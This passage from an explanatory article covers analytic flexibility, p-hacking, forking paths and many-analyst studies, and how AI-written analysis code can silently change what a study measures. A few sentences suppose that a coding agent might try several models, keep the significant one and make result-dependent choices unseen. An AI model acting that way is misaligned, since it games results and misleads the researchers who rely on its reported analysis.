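# Unexamined AI-written analysis code and the comparison with analytic flexibility

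## What is analytic flexibility, and how does AI-written code enter an analysis?

Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible analyses that a dataset and a research question allow. Two competent scientists can ask the same question of the same data and get different numbers because one dropped the incomplete records and the other kept them, or because only one adjusted for age. A scientific question rarely determines a single analysis, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou note in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). The individual choices are usually called researcher degrees of freedom, a term that the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn introduced in 2011 and that a large literature has since examined.

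Most of that literature assumes that a person makes the choices. Large language models, which generate text and code by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment, now write a good deal of the code scientists use to analyse data. That code has to deal with every missing value and duplicated record in some way, even if the scientist who asked for it never thought about them.

### One survey, from raw data to graph

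An analysis pipeline is the sequence of steps from raw data to a reported result: loading, filtering, building variables, modelling and plotting. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because it documents most of what the researchers did. They asked scientists who program how productive AI tools made them feel, and expected the highest ratings from people with little programming experience and from people who seldom test or review their code.

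Before analysing the survey's 1,272 responses, the survey team removed 283 incomplete ones, 102 from people who never program for their research, and a few smaller groups, leaving 868. Another team might have kept the incomplete responses, since respondents were free to skip questions. One exclusion came from looking at the data. Early on, an experimenter noticed that a respondent in the private sector had described a task unrelated to science. The team dropped that response and added a screening question, which ruled out nine more people.

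Then they built the variables. They replaced years of programming experience with log10(years + 1), so that going from one year to three counts for as much as going from nine to nineteen. They averaged each person's ratings of several statements into one productivity score, which treats all steps on the five-point scale as equal. They also sorted written-in job titles such as "PhD student" into one of the survey's ready-made categories.

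The authors also needed a rule for missing answers. For correlations, they used every available pair of answers. Their main regression included 602 people, although 623 had a productivity score. The difference is presumably due to a default, which is what a tool does when the user specifies nothing. By default, the regression function in R, the statistical language they used, drops any row with a missing value.

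They compared a model in which experience and coding practices had separate effects with one in which the effect of experience could depend on the practices. They reported the second, which fitted better. For the graph, they split the sample at the median practice score and drew one panel for each half, with a fitted line in each. They caution in the caption that the split is a simplification for display. Three panels or a different cut point could have given readers a different impression of the same data.

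None of this is a mistake, and the authors published their scripts, so anyone who disagrees can try the alternative. The early steps require judgement, as choosing a model does, though they can look routine. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) counts choices in both data processing and analysis as researcher degrees of freedom.

### The statistical vocabulary

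A **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if there were no effect and the assumptions of the test held. If a fair coin is tossed ten times, the chance that nine or more tosses land on the same side is 22 in 1,024, or about 0.02. Such a result is some reason to doubt the coin, but it doesn't mean the coin has a 2% chance of being fair, which is how people often misread p-values. Gelman (2014) reported in *I didn't say that! Part 2* that a misstatement of this kind got into the magazine version of one of the best-known articles on analytic flexibility, which he co-wrote.

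The **false-positive rate** is how often a test reports an effect when there is none. Many fields call a result significant when p is at most 0.05, which should limit this rate to 5%. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) write this guarantee as Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α, where α is the chosen threshold and the null hypothesis of no effect is true. The guarantee applies to an analysis fixed before anyone looks at the data, and it can fail when the choice of analysis depends on the data.

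An **estimand** is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks how a minimum wage affects employment. The analysis might cover teenagers or adults, and each population has its own null hypothesis. A line of code that seems only to filter the data therefore changes the question the analysis answers.

A **specification** is one complete set of analytic choices, such as the sample, the variables, the model and the standard errors (which measure the uncertainty in each estimate). A request that leaves some of these choices open is not a specification. Even a small difference between specifications can move a result across the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. When O'Brien and colleagues tested whether AI use differed by gender, an overall test across three categories gave p = 0.069, while the direct comparison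 of women with men gave p = 0.021. They reported both results and called the test exploratory.

**P-hacking** means trying or adjusting analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. It is similar to moving a bathroom scale to four different spots and writing down only the lowest reading.

The **garden of forking paths** is harder for researchers to notice in their own work. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, use the phrase for choices that would have differed had the data differed, even if the researcher ran only one analysis. Suppose a parent who is sure that a child has a special gift opens the school report and takes a high mark in music as confirmation. The parent checked one report and invented nothing, but would also have taken a high mark in mathematics as confirmation.

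Gelman and Loken give the example of a hypothetical study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test that refers either to health care or to the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, or, if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Let T be the test, y the data and φ the analytic choices. A researcher who preregisters a study commits to φ in advance and computes T(y; φ). A p-hacker computes many tests and reports the best one. A researcher in the garden of forking paths computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do this. When accused of p-hacking, these researchers sincerely deny it and suppose they must be computing T(y; φ).

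A result-dependent choice is one that would have been different if the results had looked different, while a result-blind choice is made without regard to how the results look. A result-dependent choice doesn't require dishonesty, but it does require someone or something to have access to the results.

### Three ways of working with a language model

The oldest arrangement is completion inside a code editor, where a model in a tool such as GitHub Copilot proposes the next line or block as the researcher types. The model's input is the text of the script near the cursor. If a researcher writes the comment "remove outliers", the model may propose a line that deletes everything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Column names and earlier code can influence that cut-off, but the data cannot because they are not in the input, although some may appear in output that a notebook stores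 next to the code.

In a chat, the researcher describes a task, receives code and runs it elsewhere. The input now holds whatever the researcher pasted, which might be column names and a few sample rows at first, and later an error message or a table of coefficients with a request to change something. The researcher controls how much of the data and results the input includes. Many chat products can also run code on an uploaded file, but that use belongs to the third arrangement.

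A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code, with little or no human input. As Gunsilius and colleagues describe it, the model produces text that names an action, such as running a script. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026), an essay on the political scientist Tom Pepinsky's website, lists what an agent does with a one-sentence request about education and political participation: it loads the data, cleans them, runs regressions, draws the graphs and saves finished tables. If the user doesn't specify a statistical model, the agent guesses one, "usually correctly" according to the essay. By the time the agent settles on a final version, its input normally includes summaries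 of the data and any estimates it has printed.

| Way of working | Who runs the code | Are the data in the model's input? | Are the results in the model's input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line suggestions | The researcher | Normally no | Normally no |
| Code requested in a chat | The researcher | Only what the researcher pastes | Only what the researcher pastes |
| Coding agent | The agent | Yes, unless someone restricts access | Yes, after the first run |

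Below, "coding assistant" covers the first two rows, in which a person runs the code. An assistant that hasn't been given the results can still write a bad filter, but it can't have chosen that filter for the p-value it produces. The researcher can choose a filter that way, by rejecting suggestions until the output looks right. An agent can make choices based on the results while nobody is watching.

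### How many researchers work this way

The most cited figure comes from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers. They surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81% had used generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, and 6% or less in public health, education and communication.

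These numbers may be too high or too low. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the agent most users named, and it recruited respondents for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts. The researchers expect that people who answered use AI more than people who did not. But the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who uses agents solely through desktop apps. Economists made up about a fifth of the sample, so the 39% is based on roughly 250 people.

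It is also out of date. The same team's follow-up, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), puts regular use among the researchers it surveyed at 40% in October. That survey was part of a trial in which 400 researchers received Claude Code for free, so it may overstate the rise in the wider profession. The trial also gives some causal evidence about which tasks researchers use AI for. Those with free access were more likely than the control group to use it for data cleaning (34% against 25%), for analysis (42% against 35%) and for robustness checks, which test whether a finding survives other reasonable choices (39% against 28%).

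Outside the social sciences the evidence is older or thinner. In the summer of 2025, 77.5% of the AI users in O'Brien and colleagues' survey named a general chat tool as their main one, and 14.4% named a developer tool such as Copilot or Claude Code. The survey used a convenience sample that was nearly all American and included many graduate students. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* summarises a count by Charles Yang, which found that only about 2.1% of scientists with GitHub profiles linked to ORCID, a registry of researchers, were using Claude Code in February 2026. The count covers one tool in one month, and presumably only use that left a trace on GitHub, so it does not contradict the survey of social scientists, but it suggests that 20% would be a poor guess for science as a whole at that date.

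We know more about which tasks researchers give to AI models than about how many researchers use them. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, classified 506 written accounts from the 2025 survey, each describing one task. Data handling came up in 24% of them, graphs in 20% and statistical analysis in 11%. So the models write code for most stages of the analysis, including the filtering and reshaping that papers tend to describe only briefly.

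### Silent drift

Some authors now say how they divided the work with AI. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty chose the statistical tests and chart types themselves and used Claude Code to help implement them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's staff, reports that Copilot wrote the code behind every number and figure in two of its sections and that its authors made all the methodological choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions of all kinds, in which people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

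This division is sensible for building a website, but it is much less clear in data analysis, where a decision about how to merge two files or treat a blank answer can change the estimand. Such a choice is a silent decision if it appears in the code but not in the paper.

Silent drift is a change in what an analysis measures or concludes, caused by code that researchers accepted without examining. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes an experiment about a fictional farming cooperative in which analysts could measure success as crop yield per hectare or as yield per dollar spent. Both measures are reasonable. Suppose a researcher who means yield per hectare asks a model whether an advisory programme raised yields, and accepts code that computes yield per dollar. The arithmetic is correct and the programme may well have done some good, but the paper reports an effect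 on yield per hectare, which nobody estimated.

Drift differs from fraud because nobody involved knows that the report is false. It also differs from p-hacking, in which the results influence the choice of analysis. Drift can come from a line of code written before any results existed, and it can raise an estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. If an agent tries several models and keeps the significant one, and the researcher accepts the output without reading it, then both have occurred, because the agent has p-hacked and the researcher's analysis has drifted.

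Everyone notices a crash, but drift can go unnoticed. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, give examples from Stata, a statistics package, that produce no error message. One command merges files on identifiers that are not unique and can match the wrong records. Another deletes duplicates by keeping whichever record comes first. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared chatbots with agents and found that agents removed almost all of the loud failures, in which a script stops or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it runs and returns a wrong value. They could count wrong values because they had the right ones to compare with. A correctly calculated yield per dollar is not a wrong value, so such a comparison would catch it only if someone had first written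 down that the study was about yield per hectare.

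## How can a choice of analysis produce a false result?

When there is no effect, a test with a false-positive rate of 5% is wrong about one time in twenty. A researcher who can choose among several tests has several chances to be wrong. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict another's, the combined risk is easy to calculate.

Let α be the significance threshold, and suppose there is no effect. A single test correctly comes out non-significant with probability 1 − α. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all k tests come out non-significant with probability (1 − α)^k. In every other case at least one test is significant, which gives:

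Pr(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)^k

Bishop and Thompson (2016), in *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining*, describe comparing two groups on ten unrelated measures. If the groups don't differ on any of them and each is tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

A researcher can reach such numbers without ten measures, because choices multiply. Suppose she wants to know whether a training course raises wages. She can keep or drop the people who left the course early, adjust for age or not, and analyse wages in dollars or as logarithms. These three two-way choices make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. If the course has no effect and each specification independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. A fourth two-way choice would double the specifications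 to 16 and raise that chance to about 56%.

### Specifications that share data

For this study 34% is too high, because the eight specifications use mostly the same people and the same wages. If the trained group happens to include a few very high earners, all eight estimates will probably be too high. If the eight specifications always agreed, the false-positive rate would be 5%, the same as for running only one. The true rate is between 5% and 34% and depends on how strongly the results are correlated. In Bishop and Thompson's simulations, the rate fell from around 40% for uncorrelated measures to around 12% for measures that correlated at 0.8.

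Overlap between analyses often reduces the risk of a false result less than one might hope. In *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) listed 48 ways to test whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect complications, using hospital data. The options included dropping or filling in missing values, summarising each patient's readings by the mean or the median, and treating oxygen as a continuous measure or dividing it into two or three categories. They then replaced the real complications with random ones, so that any significant result had to be false. At least one of the 48 tests was significant in about 70% of datasets with 100 operations and 76% of those with 3,000.

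Forty-eight independent tests would have given 91%. Solving the formula for k shows that the 48 overlapping specifications were as risky as roughly 23 to 28 independent ones.

### The simulations in *False-Positive Psychology*

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn published the best-known figures in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated experiments with 20 observations per group and no real effect, in which a researcher could use one or more of four common kinds of flexibility. For each situation they drew 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one test gave p < 0.05. In the table, the column for independent tests applies the formula above, and the last column gives their results.

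| Freedom | Results that could be significant | Rate if independent | Simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test either of two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 3 | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Test, then add 10 observations per group and test again | 2 | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 4 | 18.5% | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any pair or the overall trend | 4 | 18.5% | 12.6% |

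Each freedom looks tolerable by itself, but the false-positive rate rises as they are combined. The first two together gave 14.4%, adding gender gave 30.9%, and all four gave 60.7%, often quoted as 61%. Even at a threshold of 0.01, using all four gave false positives in 21.5% of samples.

The team also showed how this works with real people. Although a song cannot change anyone's age, they reported that, among 20 students, those who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who had listened to an instrumental piece (p = 0.040, after adjusting for the age of each student's father). Their full account showed that they had run 34 students and left out a third song. They had also asked about a dozen questions, any of which could have served as an outcome or an adjustment, and had looked at the results after roughly every ten participants.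 Without the adjustment for father's age, p was 0.33.

It is easy to read too much into the 61%. It is the risk for someone who uses all four freedoms when no effect exists, and it isn't an estimate of how many published findings are false. That share also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true (π) and on power, the chance that a test detects an effect that does exist:

share of significant results that are false = (1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + π × power]

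*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that trying several analyses raises power as well as the false-positive rate. In the paper's illustrative example, p-hacking doubles the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% and power from 20% to 40%. If half of the hypotheses are true, 20% of significant results are false both before and after the p-hacking. But power can't exceed 100%, which limits this compensation. At a false-positive rate of 61%, at least 38% of significant results would be false on the same assumption.

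Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024), in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, also object that these simulations describe single studies, while many articles report several studies with consistent methods. If a second study repeats exactly the analysis that worked in the first, both will be significant by chance only about 3% of the time (0.61 × 0.05). This does protect against false positives, but only if the analysis is repeated exactly. Simmons and colleagues reported two song experiments that seemed to support each other, although each used a different outcome measure.

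### Where the choices arise

Three of the four freedoms concern what to analyse, and the other concerns when to stop collecting data. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) drew up a much longer checklist in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*. Its 34 entries cover forming hypotheses (2), design (7), data collection (4), analysis (15) and reporting (6). They compiled the list from their own experience and earlier papers, mainly with psychology experiments in mind, and don't think it is complete. The 15 analysis entries can be sorted by pipeline step.

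| Step | Entries | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 3 | What to do with missing data and outliers; whom to include |
| Building variables | 6 | How to clean the raw measurements; which outcome to use and how to score it; how to group conditions or code traits such as age |
| Modelling | 5 | Which variables to include; which model; what to do if its assumptions fail; which estimation method, software and standard errors |
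| Judging the result | 1 | The threshold, a one- or two-sided test, any correction for multiple tests |

By this count, more than half of the analysis choices come before the model. A single entry can also contain many options. Wicherts and colleagues count seven ways to use an experimental factor with three levels: compare all three, compare any of the three pairs, or merge two levels and compare them with the third. Rules for outliers vary even more. In about 30 psychology articles reviewed by Simmons and colleagues, researchers discarded reaction times as too slow at several different cut-offs, from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each of these rules is defensible, so a researcher can justify whichever one happens to give the desired result.

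Some of these choices are easy to overlook. Statistical packages can implement the same method in slightly different ways and give different results. Even a standard analysis of variance requires a decision about how to divide the variation among the factors. SPSS offers three ways to do this, and Wicherts and colleagues note that researchers typically don't report which one they used. Their checklist has no entry for graphs, although a researcher who decides what to test after looking at a plot has already narrowed the options based on that plot.

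Ordinary data-preparation choices, such as how to filter outliers, can be as dangerous as the choice of model. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated 12 kinds of p-hacking separately. Switching among versions of a test for comparing two groups raised the false-positive rate only to about 7.5%. Trying different transformations of the variables, such as logarithms and square roots, raised it to more than 25%, and trying a dozen methods for removing outliers raised it to almost 30%. These rates depend on how many options the simulated researcher knows about and is willing to try, so they don't rank the choices in general.

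Larger samples did little to prevent false positives in most of the simulations. When there is no effect and the test's assumptions hold, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the study has 30 participants or 3,000. More data make each estimate more precise, but they don't make any single test less likely to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

### One analysis and no search

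In all of these simulations, the researcher runs several tests. Gelman and Loken argue that the p-value can be just as wrong when the researcher runs only one.

A p-value depends on all the datasets the study might have produced, so calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with each one. If the researcher would have run the same test on all of them, the usual calculation is correct. If some datasets would have led to a different test, those that would have given a significant result on that test also count as false positives. The usual calculation leaves them out, so the reported p-value is too small.

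Choosing one test after seeing the data can raise the false-positive rate as much as openly searching through several tests. Suppose a researcher measures two unrelated outcomes, plots both, and tests only the one with the larger standardised difference between the groups, at the 5% level. Her test is significant exactly when at least one of the two would have been, so her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if she had run both and reported the better one. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the version of Gelman and Loken's article published in American Scientist, says that a single test chosen in this way has the same effect as deliberate fishing. The calculation doesn't depend on the researcher's motive, so it would also apply to a coding agent that picked its test after reading the output.

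One of their real examples is a 2013 study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. The data came from 100 online volunteers and 24 students. Beall and Tracy counted red and pink together, but a pattern in only one of the colours would also have fitted their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared those days with all the others. In the same journal that year, another team compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. If red shirts had been common in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have left those days out too and felt that they were simply following the literature.

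Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis and had not searched the data for significant results. Gelman and Loken accept this but say it doesn't answer the objection, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. For the same reason, listing every analysis the authors ran isn't enough. The American Statistical Association stated in 2016 that drawing valid conclusions from p-values requires knowing at least how many analyses researchers conducted, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that one must know what the researchers would have done with different data.

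Gelman and Loken find it implausible that a researcher would have done the same analysis whatever the data, unless the researcher wrote the plan down beforehand. They find it particularly implausible when two teams with such similar questions chose different days. A researcher might instead admit that the analysis followed the data and say that a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, and say that much of their own work proceeds the same way. But a researcher who gives this reply has to give up the claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

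Gelman and Loken can show that a p-value lacks its guarantee but not how far off it is, which is the weak point of their argument. The size of the error depends on which tests the researcher would have run on different data, and nobody can observe that. They expect the error to be worst where effects are small and measurements noisy, and minor where real differences and samples are large.

They also describe researchers who tested their own finding before publishing it. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl had found a large, significant link between political extremism and how people perceive shades of grey. They repeated the study with a new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. If their first estimate was right, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59. One failed replication can't establish that forking paths caused the original finding, but it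 does show that the first p-value was weak evidence for the link.

Looking at the data before choosing an analysis is sometimes harmless. Suppose the researcher studying the training course draws a histogram of everyone's wages, without marking who took the course, and decides to use logarithms because a few people earn far more than the rest. If the course has no effect, the histogram contains no information about which group will come out ahead. Her choice depends on the data but is still result-blind, so the false-positive rate doesn't change. If she had first compared the two groups in dollars, the same decision could have been result-dependent.

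### Three problems that are easy to confuse

So far the trouble has come from choices that depend on results. Discussions of analytic flexibility often run this together with disagreement between analysts and with analyses that answer the wrong question. A little notation helps to keep them apart. Let θ be the quantity that a paper claims to estimate. The estimate from specification j is then

estimate_j = θ + b_j + e_j

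where b_j is the gap between what specification j measures and what the paper claims to measure, and e_j is the luck of the particular sample. For a specification fixed in advance, e_j averages out to about zero over many samples.

**Result-dependent choice** biases the error e_j. A researcher who picks the specification with the most impressive result tends to pick one in which chance pushed the estimate in the desired direction, so the average error is no longer zero. This happens even if every specification measures the right thing. Fixing the specification in advance prevents this bias.

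**Constant bias** enters through b_j, and fixing the specification in advance does not remove it. Suppose the survey leaves the wage blank for anyone without a job, and the code drops people with blank wages. Suppose the course changes nobody's hourly wage but helps some people find work. Of 100 people who didn't take the course, 60 have jobs and earn $15 an hour on average. Of 100 similar people who did, 60 earn the same $15 average and another 20 have found jobs at $11. The average wage among trained people with jobs is therefore $14, and the code returns an effect of minus $1.

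The subtraction is correct and the number accurately describes people with jobs, but it is a dollar too low as an estimate of the course's effect on the wage a person can earn. Nobody searched for this result, and the line that drops the blanks could have been a default. More data make the problem worse, because in a large enough sample the false result will be significant nearly every time. The 5% guarantee still holds, but for a null hypothesis about a different quantity. Mandl and colleagues make a related point about their own 48 specifications, some of which compare average oxygen levels while others compare complication rates above and below a cut-off. These are different null hypotheses, although a single vague research question covers both.

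**Spread between analysts** is the variation in the estimates that different analysts get from the same data. It can arise because they measure different things or because they handle the same sample differently. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, prescribed the estimand for their AI analysts to rule out the first cause, and the estimates still varied widely. Teams of human analysts also disagree, sometimes about the direction of an effect.

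Selecting among results raises the risk of a false positive, as Mandl and colleagues stress. Spread in the results doesn't raise it by itself. If eight teams each fix one valid specification without looking at the results, each has a false-positive rate of 5%. The person who selects need not be one of the analysts. If a journal publishes only the team with a significant result, readers face the same risk as if one researcher had tried all eight specifications and reported only the significant one.

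Agreement between estimates also does not show that they are right. If all eight teams accept the line of code that drops the blanks, their estimates can match to the cent and all be a dollar too low.

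## How much do human analysts differ on the same data?

A many-analyst study directly measures how much analysts' results differ by having them independently test the same hypothesis on the same data. The first, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards, which send a player off the pitch, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team received the same records of 146,028 pairs of players and referees, along with skin-tone ratings that two people had made from photographs. Each team chose its own method of analysis.

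The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the darkest-skinned and lightest-skinned players had the same odds of a red card, and a ratio of 1.31 means that the odds were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found significantly more red cards for darker players, and nine found no significant difference.

Most of the teams' estimates were closer together than these figures suggest. Nineteen of the 29 lie between 1.2 and 1.5, and only two are above 1.71. The table shows five of the results. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values that the data don't rule out at the 5% level, so a result is significant if the interval does not include 1.

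| Model | Adjustment variables | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 2 | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | No |
| Multilevel and logistic regression | 3 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Linear probability model | 6 | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |
| Poisson regression | 1 | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

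Counting significant results is a poor way to measure how much analysts disagree. Two teams arrived at the same estimate, 1.28, but only one of their results was significant. Another team's estimate of 1.03 was significant even though it showed hardly any difference. Neither the lowest nor the highest estimate was significant, and the interval around the highest is so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

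The teams' methods varied a great deal. All of them accounted for the number of games, but beyond that they used 21 different combinations of adjustment variables, and three teams adjusted for nothing else. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

One episode shows how easily results can influence analytic choices, even in a project that studies them. After the teams had seen each other's results, one team leader noticed that adjusting for a player's club and league might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. There was a good argument against using those variables, because the data recorded a player's club at the time of collection, not when he got the card. Nobody had acted on that argument before seeing the results, although it was just as good then. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used the variables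 to rerun their models without them, and let those teams revise their final choice.

### Brain scans, finance and immigration

Brain imaging leaves more room for choice, because analysts must clean and align the scans before testing anything. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a study in which 70 teams analysed scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes the task as nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular brain region was significantly active. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

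The teams mostly agreed on some questions. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, reports that 84% of teams answered yes to one question and about 6% did to at least two others. For five of the nine questions, however, between about a fifth and 37% of teams answered yes, so a reader who picked one team's paper at random would have had that same chance of getting the minority answer.

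Analysts agreed more in a later study, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which covers 38 independent analyses of brain activity measured with near-infrared light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

In *Nonstandard Errors*, a finance paper by Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 164 teams tested six hypotheses on the same sample. The paper uses the term "nonstandard error" for how much an estimate varies from analyst to analyst, by analogy with the standard error, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample. The two kinds of error were about equally large. If they are also unrelated, the true uncertainty is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, times a single team's standard error.

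Peer feedback reduced the nonstandard errors. It is less clear whether better teams disagree less. The working paper version of *Nonstandard errors* reported only a weak relation between the size of these errors and the quality of the work, but the published version (2024) reports smaller errors for research that is more reproducible or rated more highly by peers.

The most thorough attempt to explain the spread came from Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, using a long-running survey with data from 31 countries. To discourage teams from favoring particular results, they had each team submit a plan before running its models and made everyone who finished a co-author, whatever they found.

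Even so, a quarter of the 1,253 estimates were significantly negative, about 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

Breznau and colleagues then listed 166 decisions behind the models and tested how well the 107 shared by at least three teams predicted the estimates. Those decisions explained 2.6% of the variance. After the researchers also accounted for the analysts' characteristics, 95.2% remained unexplained.

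Another of their calculations suggests that the results were not close to random. They had a computer generate 2,304 models by varying 23 decisions. The models differed only in those decisions, so the decisions together determined every result. Yet the decisions explained only about 16% of the variance, probably because the effect of one choice depends on the others. Leaving out a country might raise the estimate with one set of survey years and lower it with another, and an analysis that mostly adds up the average effect of each choice misses this. So a reader who learns one or two of the choices behind a paper still can't tell which way they pushed the estimate.

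The organisers also checked every team's code. Some results then changed, because of coding mistakes or because the code did not contain the model the team had intended. This comes close to silent drift, and it happened to people who were testing a hypothesis carefully and knew that others would inspect their work. Breznau and colleagues add that some analytic decisions are so small that they "often do not even register as decisions".

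### One hundred published studies

Because a single question might be unusually easy to answer in different ways, a group led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi extended the approach in 2026 to 100 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's summary, 457 analysts received the original data and the main research question, were free to choose their methods, and produced 504 reanalyses.

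*Same Data, Different Results* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2026) reports that most reanalyses supported the original study's main claim, but effect sizes often differed considerably. All the analysts of a study matched the original result in only about a third of cases. Both can be true because about five people analysed each study, and one dissenter was enough to prevent full agreement. Experienced analysts also diverged. Observational studies held up less well than experiments, which makes sense if more complex data leave analysts more options.

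Fields are hard to rank by how much their analysts disagree because the studies measured disagreement in different ways. The review *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* includes only three many-analyst studies from the social sciences: the football study, one in economics by Huntington-Klein and colleagues, and one by Hoogeveen and colleagues. The reviewers had to leave out the brain-imaging study because its main result was a set of yes-or-no answers, and the immigration study because teams reported several estimates for the same hypothesis.

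### Do analysts find what they believe?

Before the analysis began, participants in the immigration study said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between these views and the results. Four years later, in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reached a different conclusion from the same data. They report that pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration increases support for social programmes, while anti-immigration teams tended to find that it reduces support.

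They say the earlier analysis missed this because it held the teams' specifications constant. For example, if opponents of immigration preferred to measure it by yearly arrivals, and this measure gave more negative estimates, opponents and supporters who both used it would still get similar results. Beliefs would then seem irrelevant, even though they had determined who used that measure. In the actual data, five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two camps. Only anti-immigration teams used the specifications with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

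This evidence calls for caution, partly because only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration. The average estimates were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a small difference of 0.033 standard deviations. The difference grew to 0.085 only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for other characteristics, mainly the teams' academic disciplines. They call their evidence exploratory.

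In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, the sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but traced the association to what they call a coding error. The classification of disciplines effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a team that is the only one in its category does not affect the estimated influence of ideology, because the adjustment for that category absorbs the team's results. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the classification, the association was no longer significant.

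Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They found an effect of analysts' ideology on their results in 88% of 883 specifications, using a lenient significance threshold of 0.10. Their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, could not distinguish the effect from zero in 81 of 84 specifications.

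The critics have the stronger case on the evidence so far. The result appears only with a particular adjustment and may depend on how four teams are classified, so it isn't strong support for a general claim about ideology. But a non-significant result with nine teams on one side can't rule out an influence. Beliefs could also account for only a small part of the differences between teams. In one of Borjas and Breznau's main regressions, ideology, discipline, skill, experience and team size together explain about 7% of the variation in the estimates.

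### Was the question too vague?

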